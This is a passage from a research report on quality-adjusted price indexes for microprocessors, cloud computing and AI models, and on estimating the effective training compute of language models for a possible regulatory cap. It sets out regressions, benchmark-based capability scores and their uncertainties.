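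BLS concluded that the regression left out important variables and that a fall of 42% a year had little support. It also cited a trade website's tests, which found that performance rose only about 25% in total between 2011 and 2015. The larger regressions fit better, but this does not show that they are more accurate, because specifications had also fitted prices well in the work of Byrne and colleagues while missing the improvement in core design. BLS accepted that the official index had probably understated the fall in prices, but the size of the error is much less certain.

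For its own index, BLS chose a different benchmark, PassMark, which averages eight tests and has results for more of the cheaper chips. It includes the PassMark score in every regression and lets a statistical procedure choose the other variables:

1. Divide the chips at random into ten groups.
2. Fit the candidate regressions to nine groups and predict the prices in the tenth.
3. Repeat until each group has served as the test group, then start again with a new random division, 500 times in all.
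4. Choose the number of variables with the smallest average squared error, and then the best-fitting regression of that size.

The procedure guards against regressions that fit the existing data closely but predict new prices badly. BLS repeats it every quarter, so the list of characteristics can change as chips change. In a trial on data from 2009 to 2017, desktop chip prices fell by about 11% a year. When BLS applied these estimates to the desktop chips in its microprocessor index, the index fell by 39% between January 2009 and March 2015, compared with 31% for the published index.

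BLS began using the method in its official statistics with the figures for January 2018. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) reports the first results, in which the procedure selected the numbers of cores and threads (sequences of instructions that a chip can run at once) alongside the PassMark benchmark. BLS requires PassMark because it can capture improvements that the specifications miss. However, the benchmark's coefficient was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. At that value, a chip with a 20% higher score and the same cores and threads would have counted as only about 3% better.

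Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, report a negative PassMark coefficient when they include all the specifications. They also report that the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 at the start of 2009 to 11,221 at the end of 2019. If the average price within that range stayed about the same, the price per point fell by roughly 10% a year, close to the 11% in BLS's trial.

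Like the unstable coefficients in Pakes's data, the wrong sign does not necessarily invalidate the price index, because BLS uses only the coefficient on the time indicator.

### Rented computers

Cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour, and they sometimes improve the chips behind a service without changing its price. In 2017 Amazon announced a new generation of one service with 14% better performance at the same price, and the only change it announced was a newer microprocessor. In 2023 BLS published exploratory hedonic regressions for services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, using prices from the second quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2019.

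The explanatory variables included memory, storage, the type of drive and whether the service came with Windows. For Amazon, BLS could also use the company's own measure of processor performance, the EC2 Compute Unit (ECU). Microsoft and Google published nothing similar, so BLS used specifications such as clock speed and cache for their services. It also ran the Amazon regressions once with the ECU and once with specifications, to see whether specifications could replace the ECU.

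The regressions explained between 93% and more than 99% of the variation in prices, but their estimates of price change were imprecise. With the ECU, the Amazon regressions showed a price change in only two of eight pairs of quarters, a fall of 3% and a rise of 7%, and neither was statistically significant. With clock speed and other specifications, the corresponding figures were −4% and +7%. The coefficient on the ECU fell from 1.9 in the first pair of quarters to −0.8 in the last. Each provider used only a few kinds of chip, so the regressions had little information to separate processor performance from the number of virtual processors a customer rents.

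By 2021 Amazon had stopped publishing the ECU. BLS considered the specifications an adequate substitute. That is reassuring for that period, but it is little evidence that they would remain adequate after a change in chip design as large as the move to multiple cores. The models remain exploratory, and in late 2025 BLS's *PPI Research* page listed the work among its research articles.

The experience with chips supports using measured performance when a new design makes a specification a poor guide to what a product can do. For AI models, the measure would be capability scores, because a parameter count no longer means the same thing once some parameters are inactive. But the choice of benchmark determines which improvements count. Extra cores do little to raise SPEC's speed score, and neither SPEC score reflected the graphics processors that Intel began to build into its chips. An agency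 also risks losing a measure that a company controls, because the company can withdraw it, as Amazon did with the ECU.

### Disputes over the method

Gorajek (2021) argues that influential criticisms of the time-dummy method, including the National Research Council's in 2002, are flawed. Byrne and colleagues took Pakes's objection to constant coefficients seriously but had too few chips to run a separate regression for each year. As a compromise, they used two-year regressions, which let the coefficients change gradually.

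Adams and Sawyer tested how that kind of simplicity affects accuracy. They generated artificial chip markets that resembled Intel's in selected quarters, with separate patterns of price and quality for new, continuing and discontinued chips, and compared four hedonic methods on small samples. The simple time-dummy index had the smallest average error, even when error was measured against a more flexible method's result for the whole artificial market. In their main example, adding indicators for new and discontinued chips improved accuracy only with more than about 500 observations, whereas BLS had 81 in its first official regression. There are also few leading AI models, so a regulator might likewise have to accept some bias to get a more stable estimate.

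Gorajek also points out that statisticians can interpret any price index as an econometric estimate and calculate its margin of error. BLS's first official regression estimated the quarterly price change for desktop chips at +0.7%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so prices could easily have fallen or risen by several percent. An agency can revise its methods and average such errors over many quarters, but a developer whose model falls just above a legal limit would have good reason to contest a single estimate with a margin that wide.

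Another objection is that a computer's value to its owner depends partly on future software. Pakes treats a computer as something people buy and use up within one period when he argues that a hedonic index bounds the change in the cost of living. Feenstra and Knittel, in *Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, consider machines that last for years while software changes. A buyer may pay for more speed than current programs need because future programs will need it. They find that the usual hedonic methods then fail to give valid bounds on the true price of computer services, and that the error depends on how software and hardware work together. AI models raise a similar problem when developers can improve results after training with better tools or more test-time compute.

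Other economists think official adjustments are too small. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, note that agencies apply hedonic methods conservatively and that quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year count as outliers, while their own price index for the use of AI models falls by about 94% a year. They acknowledge that such a large correction is appropriate only to the extent that better benchmark results translate into economic value. For a training cap, benchmark results must track the capabilities the cap is meant to limit rather than economic value.

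## A price index for AI services built on benchmark scores

Most providers of AI models charge by the token and seldom change a model's price much after release. Customers get improvements mainly through new models, which often cost about as much as the ones they surpass. A matched-model index misses these improvements, as it did with Intel's chips. Zhu therefore built a hedonic index that measures quality with a capability score, much as Byrne and colleagues used the SPEC score. No benchmark covers every AI model, so Zhu had to estimate the capability scores first. In November 2026 Zhu revised the paper, lowering the main estimate and withdrawing one result.

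### Capability scores from many benchmarks

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. The prices for every month but the last come from archived web pages. They are list prices for text and code services, so they leave out discounts. Zhu also collected 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks for 782 models. Only 500 models have both a price and enough scores for the index.

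The capability scores come from an equation that educational testers developed to compare people who sat different exams:

logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score as a proportion, logit(s) is the log-odds of that score, θ is the model's capability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination parameter, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

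Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with a capability of 1 should score about 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. If another model has been run only on the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability is about 2, and it would probably score 88% on the easier one. This works only if some models have been run on both benchmarks, because otherwise there is no way to tell how much harder the second one is.

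Anchor benchmarks link older and newer models because both have scores on them. Zhu required each anchor to have at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after it, and the later scores still had to vary. Ten benchmarks qualified, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Zhu estimated the difficulty and discrimination of these ten first, then held those values fixed while estimating everything else. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale, but a fault in the anchors affects every model's score.

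### A price fall that comes from new models

Zhu then fitted a time-dummy regression to 13 months of prices at a time:

ln p = α + βθ + δₜ + error

The coefficient β, the price gradient, is the increase in log price associated with one more unit of capability. The coefficient δₜ is the price level in month t at constant capability. Zhu ran the regression on 13-month windows, each starting one month after the previous one, and linked the changes in δ between the last two months of each window into an index. This method allows the gradient to change over time. The gradient fell by about half between the first window and the last, so a single regression for the whole period would have been misleading.

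From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in log price, or about 40%. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.89. Matched-model indexes for the same months fell by 0.07 a year, or 7%.

The regression also splits each monthly change into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year. The improvement in average capability was worth 0.58 a year, which accounts for more than all of the estimated fall in the quality-adjusted price. The entire fall therefore depends on the capability scores being right.

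Half of the index's total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43% of the September change. Models on sale in both months contributed almost nothing. Starting the index one month later, which leaves out the February drop, lowers the annual rate to 0.43. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A correction to effective compute estimated over a similar period could also depend on a few releases.

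Zhu's earlier version reported a fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026. Zhu took prices for that month alone from live web pages instead of archived ones. There were 295 listings in July, and 286 of them had no match in August, although the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero. Zhu concluded that the August movement reflected the change of source and ended the main index in July.

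### Six suspect anchors

Benchmark questions can leak into training data, and a model that has trained on them will score above its real capability. Zhu planned to check for this by comparing models released before and after each anchor's publication. For seven of the ten anchors, the data included almost no models old enough for this comparison.

A second test compared models by year of release. Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way (MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC) gave systematically different results for different years, even among models with the same estimated capability. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of those on the other benchmarks, so differences in how they ran the tests could also matter.

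Zhu removed the six suspect anchors and re-estimated the capability scores. The new ranking of models was almost identical to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the index changed much more. The table gives the annual fall in log price under three treatments of the errors in the capability scores, with 95% intervals.

| Treatment of errors | All ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
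| Random draws (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| No correction | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The largest change is 0.51, from 0.89 to 0.38. With the main method, the change is 0.17, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All six estimates are still several times the matched-model rate. We can be fairly confident that matched models miss most of the fall, but much less confident about its size.

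### Why the same ranking can give a different index

The index can change even when the ranking does not. Suppose model A costs $1 and model B costs $4 in month 1. In month 2, a better model, C, is released at $4. To calculate the index, a statistician uses the prices of A and B to estimate what C would have cost in month 1.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of A, B and C | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 3 and 4 |
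| Effect of one more unit on the month 1 price | 4 times | 2 times |
| Estimated month 1 price of C | $16 | $8 |
| Index for month 2 (month 1 = 100) | 25 | 50 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order and put C one unit above B. But the gap between A and B is twice as large on scale 2, so the same price difference is spread over twice as many units. Each unit is worth less, including the one between B and C. By contrast, doubling every number on scale 1 would not have changed the result.

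The result was similar when Zhu removed the anchors. Without any correction for errors, the average gain in capability rose only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. The median price gradient fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

Most of the other evidence for Zhu's capability scores doesn't show whether the gaps between them are the right size either. The scores have a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with a capability index from Epoch AI. But rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so Scales 1 and 2 would get the same result on any such check.

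### How errors in the scores change the slope

The capability scores are estimates, with standard errors that range from 0.033 to 3.337 and have a median of 0.135. Random errors in capability normally flatten the price gradient, as errors in compute do in the capability regression. The index then adjusts less for the higher capability of new models and falls more slowly.

Zhu's main method draws 20 random values for each model's capability from the range consistent with its benchmark scores. Zhu calculates the index for each set of draws and combines the results, so the final interval includes the uncertainty about capability. However, the draws do not use prices, and their randomness flattens the gradient further, to about 61% of its uncorrected value. Zhu chose this method before seeing any results and acknowledges that it biases the gradient toward zero.

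Regression calibration moves each estimate toward the average capability of the models that entered the data in the same month. The share of its distance from that average that an estimate keeps is

λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the estimate's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average. With Zhu's value of 0.275 for τ², an estimate with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average. One with a standard error of 0.5 keeps only 52%.

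Correcting for random errors usually makes a slope steeper, but here the calibrated gradient was flatter than the uncorrected one, 0.82 compared with 1.00. The unevenness of the errors may explain this, since calibration moves poorly measured models a long way and barely moves the others. Zhu does not know which of the three treatments is right and recommends that an agency publish the range of results from all of them.

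The scores are most precise for the most capable models, which developers and leaderboard operators test on more benchmarks. The median standard error is 0.084 in the top fifth of models and 0.187 in the bottom fifth. Precision at the top is useful for a training cap, which would mainly affect leading models. But the slope of the reference line also depends on older and weaker models, whose scores are the least precise.

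### The price of a completed task

An answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low, because a reasoning-trained model may write thousands of tokens before giving it. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Three versions of the index gave annual changes in log price of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals included zero.

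The main problem was that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Zhu withdrew the conclusion, made in the earlier version of the paper, that the price per task had stopped falling.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, had better data on this point because they knew how many tokens each model used on each benchmark. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025 among models that offered the best combinations of price and performance. Across all models, it fell roughly half as fast. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater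 length.

### Following the cheapest model

Many studies of AI prices choose a level of performance on one benchmark and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it, instead of using capability scores. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Epoch AI estimates that the price of GPT-4's performance on this test fell 40-fold a year. Its estimates across six benchmarks and various performance levels range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

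Zhu's main estimate, by comparison, is a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. This differs partly because Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few cost-conscious customers would choose, but the period it covers probably matters more. In Zhu's data for 2025 and 2026, even the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

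A threshold study only needs to establish whether a model has passed a certain level, so the spacing of the scale doesn't matter. Researchers could apply this approach to compute by recording the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given score. But a new model that outperforms every dense model would have no figure, and a training cap is most likely to concern models of this kind.

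### Other ways of combining benchmarks

The OECD's quality-adjusted indicators use a simpler capability score. According to the method note for the OECD's *AIKoD data*, the score for text models is a weighted average of benchmarks for high-school tasks, graduate-level tasks, novel tasks and people's preferences between answers. The OECD scores image and audio models separately. It also adjusts prices for reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but do not see. The note defines the adjustment as visible output tokens divided by all output tokens. That would make a reasoning-trained model look cheaper rather than more expensive, so the published formula is probably inverted.

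André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that the OECD's index fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu converts this to a fall of 0.88 a year in log price, just inside the six estimates' range of 0.34 to 0.89. The OECD figure covers an earlier period and more kinds of models, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to Zhu's. It fits nearly the same equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. It estimates all the benchmarks together and uses a single anchor, WinoGrande, only to set the zero point and the unit. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now calculated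 from 41 benchmarks.

In both Zhu's method and this one, the data determine each benchmark's weight, whereas the OECD chooses the weights itself. The weights are still somewhat arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. A single number also hides differences between developers. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

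In Ho and colleagues' main equation, capability rises linearly with the log-odds of the score. They also tested a straight line between 0% and 100%, on which every percentage point counts the same. Both versions predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the benchmark results alone do not determine how far apart models are near the top or bottom of a test.

### From prices to compute

Effective compute has the same spacing problem. In the example with models A, B and C, let each dollar stand for 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and suppose that A and B are dense models and C is a mixture-of-experts model. C was trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On scale 1, a dense model would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a compute-equivalent gain of 4. On scale 2, it would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 2. C would therefore exceed a legal cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on effective compute on scale 1 but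 not on scale 2, even though both scales rank the three models in the same order.

Ho and colleagues' estimates of algorithmic progress show how much the slope can matter. In their version of the capability regression, k is the slope on the natural logarithm of training compute and b measures the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated k within families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. As an alternative, they estimated one slope from all models with known or estimated compute.

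| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.22 | 2.7-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| Average of the three Llama families | 0.168 | 6-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

The slope for all models is probably too steep, because later models had better training methods as well as more compute. Among the three families, the choice of slope alone changes the result by a factor of five. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

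Small errors in capability scores also produce large errors in compute estimates. In one test, Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on ones they do not. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it were real, it would be equivalent to doubling a model's training compute at their average slope.

Random errors in capability are less of a problem here than in Zhu's index because capability is the outcome in the capability regression. Such errors make the slope less precise but don't bias it. Leaked benchmark questions can bias the slope because they systematically raise some models' scores.

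The price data are of little use for estimating training compute. A developer can charge little for a small model that was expensive to train, for instance because it learned from an unusually large amount of text. Prices also depend on hardware costs and competition. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at models that anyone may download and run, then dividing by the fall in hardware prices. They found that the efficiency of running models, rather than training them, improved about threefold a year.

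A model's price can change every month, but its training compute is fixed once training ends. A matched-model index of training compute would therefore never change, so every estimate of progress has to come from comparing different models.

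## A regression across 809 released language models

The closest existing example of a hedonic regression for effective compute is one that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They ask whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning proprietary technology that gets more out of the same compute. They don't call the regression hedonic, but it has the form of a time-dummy regression, with a test score as the outcome and training compute as the main characteristic. They published the coefficients, so anyone can work out what the regression implies for a particular model and how much the answer changes with the sample.

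### The equation and the data

The equation is

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

Here y is a model's MMLU-Pro score after the correction for guessing, C is its training compute, and ε is the residual. δₜ is an indicator for which of three periods the model was released in, with the first, October 2022 to September 2023, as the baseline. νⱼ is an indicator for the developer. Ten major developers, such as Meta, Google and DeepSeek, have one each. The rest are divided into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the lowest average is the baseline.

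Most of the scores and parameter counts come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the company Hugging Face. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a list by TIGER Labs, which created MMLU-Pro. Some of the scores on that list were reported by the models' developers. The leaderboard does not give the number of training tokens, so the researchers collected it by hand from developers' pages and papers, then calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They left out ten reasoning-trained models.

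The sample contains less information about compute than the same number of independently trained models would. On the leaderboard, 770 of the models derive from only 211 base models, because many are fine-tuned versions of somebody else's model. Mertens and colleagues gave each fine-tuned version the token count of its base, so fifty versions of one Llama model supply fifty scores but roughly one value of C.

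Developers of large closed models don't publish parameter or token counts, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website whose *Models Table* covers more than 700 language models. They repeated the analysis without these 16 and found the same broad pattern.

### How much the slope matters

The estimated slope β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789. The coefficient for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, or about 7.5, as Mertens and colleagues report.

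The slope has a standard error of 0.192. Moving it two standard errors in either direction, with the period coefficient unchanged, gives gains from about 4 to about 50. The timing is also odd, because all of the estimated progress came between the first and second periods. The coefficient for the middle period is 0.702, which already implies a gain of 7.8.

Mertens and colleagues ran the same regression on the major developers' models alone, and then separately on the halves of that group below and above the median training compute. The table shows the results. Its last column uses their coefficients in a further calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024.

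| Models in the regression | Slope | Coefficient for last period | Implied gain | Effective compute of DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 61 of the 122, below median compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 61 of the 122, above median compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

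The implied gain is 1.7 for the smaller models and 51 for the larger ones. Much of the difference comes from the slope. With the full sample's period coefficient of 0.692, a slope of 1.096 gives a gain of 4.3 and a slope of 0.467 gives 30. The period coefficients for all 122 major-developer models and for the smaller half are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The last column uses the imputation method. DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.2%, which is 1.005 in log-odds, and the question is how much compute a Meta model of the first period would have needed to score as well. In the full sample the constant is −21.10 and Meta's coefficient is 0.535, so

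log₁₀ C′ = (1.005 + 21.10 − 0.535)/0.789 = 27.3

The four estimates differ by a factor of about 1,200, and all are far outside the data. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and even the lowest estimate extrapolates to more than 170 times that amount. A training cap mostly concerns large models, which would favour the slope of 0.467, but that slope gives the least believable estimate.

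Effective compute also depends on the choice of reference developer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as the small developers. In the full-sample regression, DeepSeek-V3's effective compute is 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the reference is a small developer and 1.7 × 10²⁶ if it is Microsoft. A regulator that names a dense transformer as the reference architecture must therefore also decide how skilled a developer to assume.

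It is unclear why the slope is so much flatter for larger models. Extra compute may bring smaller gains at that scale, but errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope, and those figures are least reliable for the large closed models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time. It was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, but the difference had a standard error of 0.19, so the test could have detected only a large change.

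Some algorithmic improvements help only at large scale, so Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured algorithmic progress may come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. In a regression like this one, the slope on compute would capture part of the benefit of such improvements, so the period indicators would understate that benefit.

### The spread within one developer

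Release period, developer and compute together account for 53% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues also convert the remaining variation, the residual, into a compute factor. After removing the effects of developer and period, they find that among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into MMLU-Pro scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the ratio is 186.

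Suppose a regulator knows a model's developer, release date and training compute, and the regression estimates its effective compute at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the spread is symmetric, the middle 80% of such models would lie between about 1.6 × 10²⁴ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the average gain of 7.5 is exactly right, it could therefore be of little use for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a cap.

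The regulator could narrow the range by testing the model and using its actual score, as in the calculation for DeepSeek-V3. This treats the whole residual as real efficiency. Some of it surely is, because developers experiment and some experiments work. But Mertens and colleagues also list specialisation and fine-tuning among the likely causes, and a model tuned to do well on multiple-choice questions would get a high effective compute without being more capable in general. The residual also includes errors in C. The regression can't separate these causes, but a cap should count real efficiency and exclude gains that are specific to one test.

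### Total or active parameters

Mertens and colleagues define N simply as the number of parameters, which leaves open how they counted a mixture-of-experts model. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3 settles it for that model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. The two ways of counting give

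total: 6 × 671 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

active: 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Mertens and colleagues list the model at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches the total. The notes to the *Models Table* also define the parameter count of mixture-of-experts models as total weights, so any of the 16 closed models that use this architecture have the same problem.

Counting total parameters overstates the operations in DeepSeek-V3's training by a factor of 18. With the published coefficients held fixed, the model looks about 10 times as efficient as a typical DeepSeek model of its period when total parameters are counted, and about 180 times as efficient when only active parameters are counted. The overstatement may help explain why DeepSeek, which is known for cheap training, has the lowest efficiency of the ten major developers, only 2.3 times that of small developers.

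Counting total parameters removes most of the new architecture's saving from the data, because the saving comes largely from not using all of those parameters. Counting active parameters keeps the saving in the data, but the equation has no indicator for architecture. The saving therefore appears in the developer's coefficient if one company adopts the design early, in the period coefficient if many adopt it at once, or in the residual. A higher period coefficient would also raise the estimated gain for new dense models, although they don't benefit from the design.

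The most damaging mistake would be to estimate the gain using one parameter count and apply it to compute calculated with the other. Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's compute by 7.5 gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute is based on active parameters and 4.5 × 10²⁶ if it is based on total parameters. If effective compute were capped at 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would comply under the first figure, but the second is 4.5 times the cap. The imputation method is safer because C′ depends on the model's score and the reference line, not on the model's own compute. However, the reference line must still be fitted to models whose compute is correct.

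### Estimates for closed models

Errors are larger for closed models. Mertens and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the *Models Table* lists it with 5.4 trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-sixtieth as much, and rates this figure as low-precision. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and considers the cluster size and duration better known than the FLOP count. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

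This figure affects one of the study's main findings. Mertens and colleagues compare GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, with Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. They attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress, 0.3 to the developers and −1.3 to the individual models, which makes GPT-4.5 look strangely inefficient. (The parts miss the total by 0.1 because of rounding.) With Epoch AI's 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.5 instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look inefficient. The hardware-based range gives 1.7 to 2.3. So compute probably remains the largest single cause of progress among leading models, but its share could be well below the 80% to 90% that they report.

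Epoch AI's figures come with a different danger. Where a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known, leaving out those less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute.
3. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and take the median across benchmarks.

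Using these estimates in a regression of scores on compute would be circular, because the models would lie near the line by construction. The fit would improve and the standard errors would shrink even though no new information had been added.

The procedure is nevertheless a working example of the imputation method, because step 3 finds C′ for a reference group of efficient recent models. Epoch AI tested it by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest miss was DeepSeek-V2, the only mixture-of-experts model among the published test cases, with an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. (The true figure counts active parameters: the model has 21 billion of them, and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024) gives 8.1 trillion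 training tokens.)

A single ratio of 4.6 is weak evidence of the compute-equivalent gain from mixture-of-experts, because large errors occur for ordinary dense models too. For one of the dense Llama 3 models, the estimate was too high by a factor of 3.2.

### One line for each family

Unlike a regression across all released models, comparisons within a model family, such as the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, hold the training method roughly constant. Ho and colleagues note that compute and algorithmic innovation have risen together so closely that it is hard to attribute an improvement to either one, which is partly why they estimated slopes within Llama families.

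Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the idea to 77 base models from 21 families. They first reduced the scores on eight benchmarks to a few capability measures with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted averages accounting for most of the variation. The first measure, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. They then related each measure S to compute within each family f:

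S = θ_f log C + ν_f

The fit was close within model families, with an R² above 0.9. No single line fit all the families, because some gain much more capability than others from the same compute.

In principle, solving the equation for C gives a clear way to state effective compute. A researcher picks one family as an explicit baseline, say Llama 2, and finds the compute at which its line reaches another model's S. This also works for models whose training compute is secret, since S depends only on benchmark scores. Because each family has its own slope and intercept, the gain of one family over another changes with scale, as it does in Gundlach and colleagues' account. However, Ruan and colleagues point out that most families have only three to five models, which makes a slope hard to estimate and even harder to extrapolate.

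Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, deal with the shortage by giving all families the same slopes and only the intercept to themselves. One model is then enough to place a family. In their equation a skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

Maia Polo and colleagues borrowed this form from economists who study the efficiency of firms, and they interpret the intercept α_f as the family's efficiency in turning compute into skill. If a mixture-of-experts family and a dense family appeared in the same regression, the difference between their intercepts would be the natural estimate of the architecture's advantage. But, as Maia Polo and colleagues say, the intercept also reflects everything else particular to the family, including the quality of its data and its post-training, the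 training that follows the main run.

The equation also makes it hard to reduce compute to a single number, because it allows two models trained with the same compute to have quite different skills. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10²² FLOP, and so does a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. To find C′, a regulator would therefore have to specify the reference model's ratio of tokens to parameters, for example the ratio that gives the best performance for the compute.

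### Adding design features

When price statisticians can list a machine's components, they normally use those rather than an indicator for its manufacturer. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the equivalent for language models. It catalogues 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, all dense transformers without fine-tuning, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. The architectural features include the number and width of layers, the type of normalisation (which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range) and how the model encodes word position. The data features include the number of tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text.

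Many developers do not disclose the mix of their training data, so Liu and colleagues estimated part of the mix from the models' output. They prompted each model with only the marker that begins a text, collected 5,000 to 10,000 of the resulting passages, and used another language model to sort them by type. Where the true mix was known, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web text in training. Estimates of finer features of style were less reliable. The result is encouraging for regulators because the method recovers an undisclosed characteristic from the product itself.

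They then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks with a method that combines many small decision trees. One version used only parameter and token counts, and the other could add any feature that improved the predictions. They tested both versions on language models left out of the training data.

| Benchmark | Average error, parameters and tokens only | Average error, all features |
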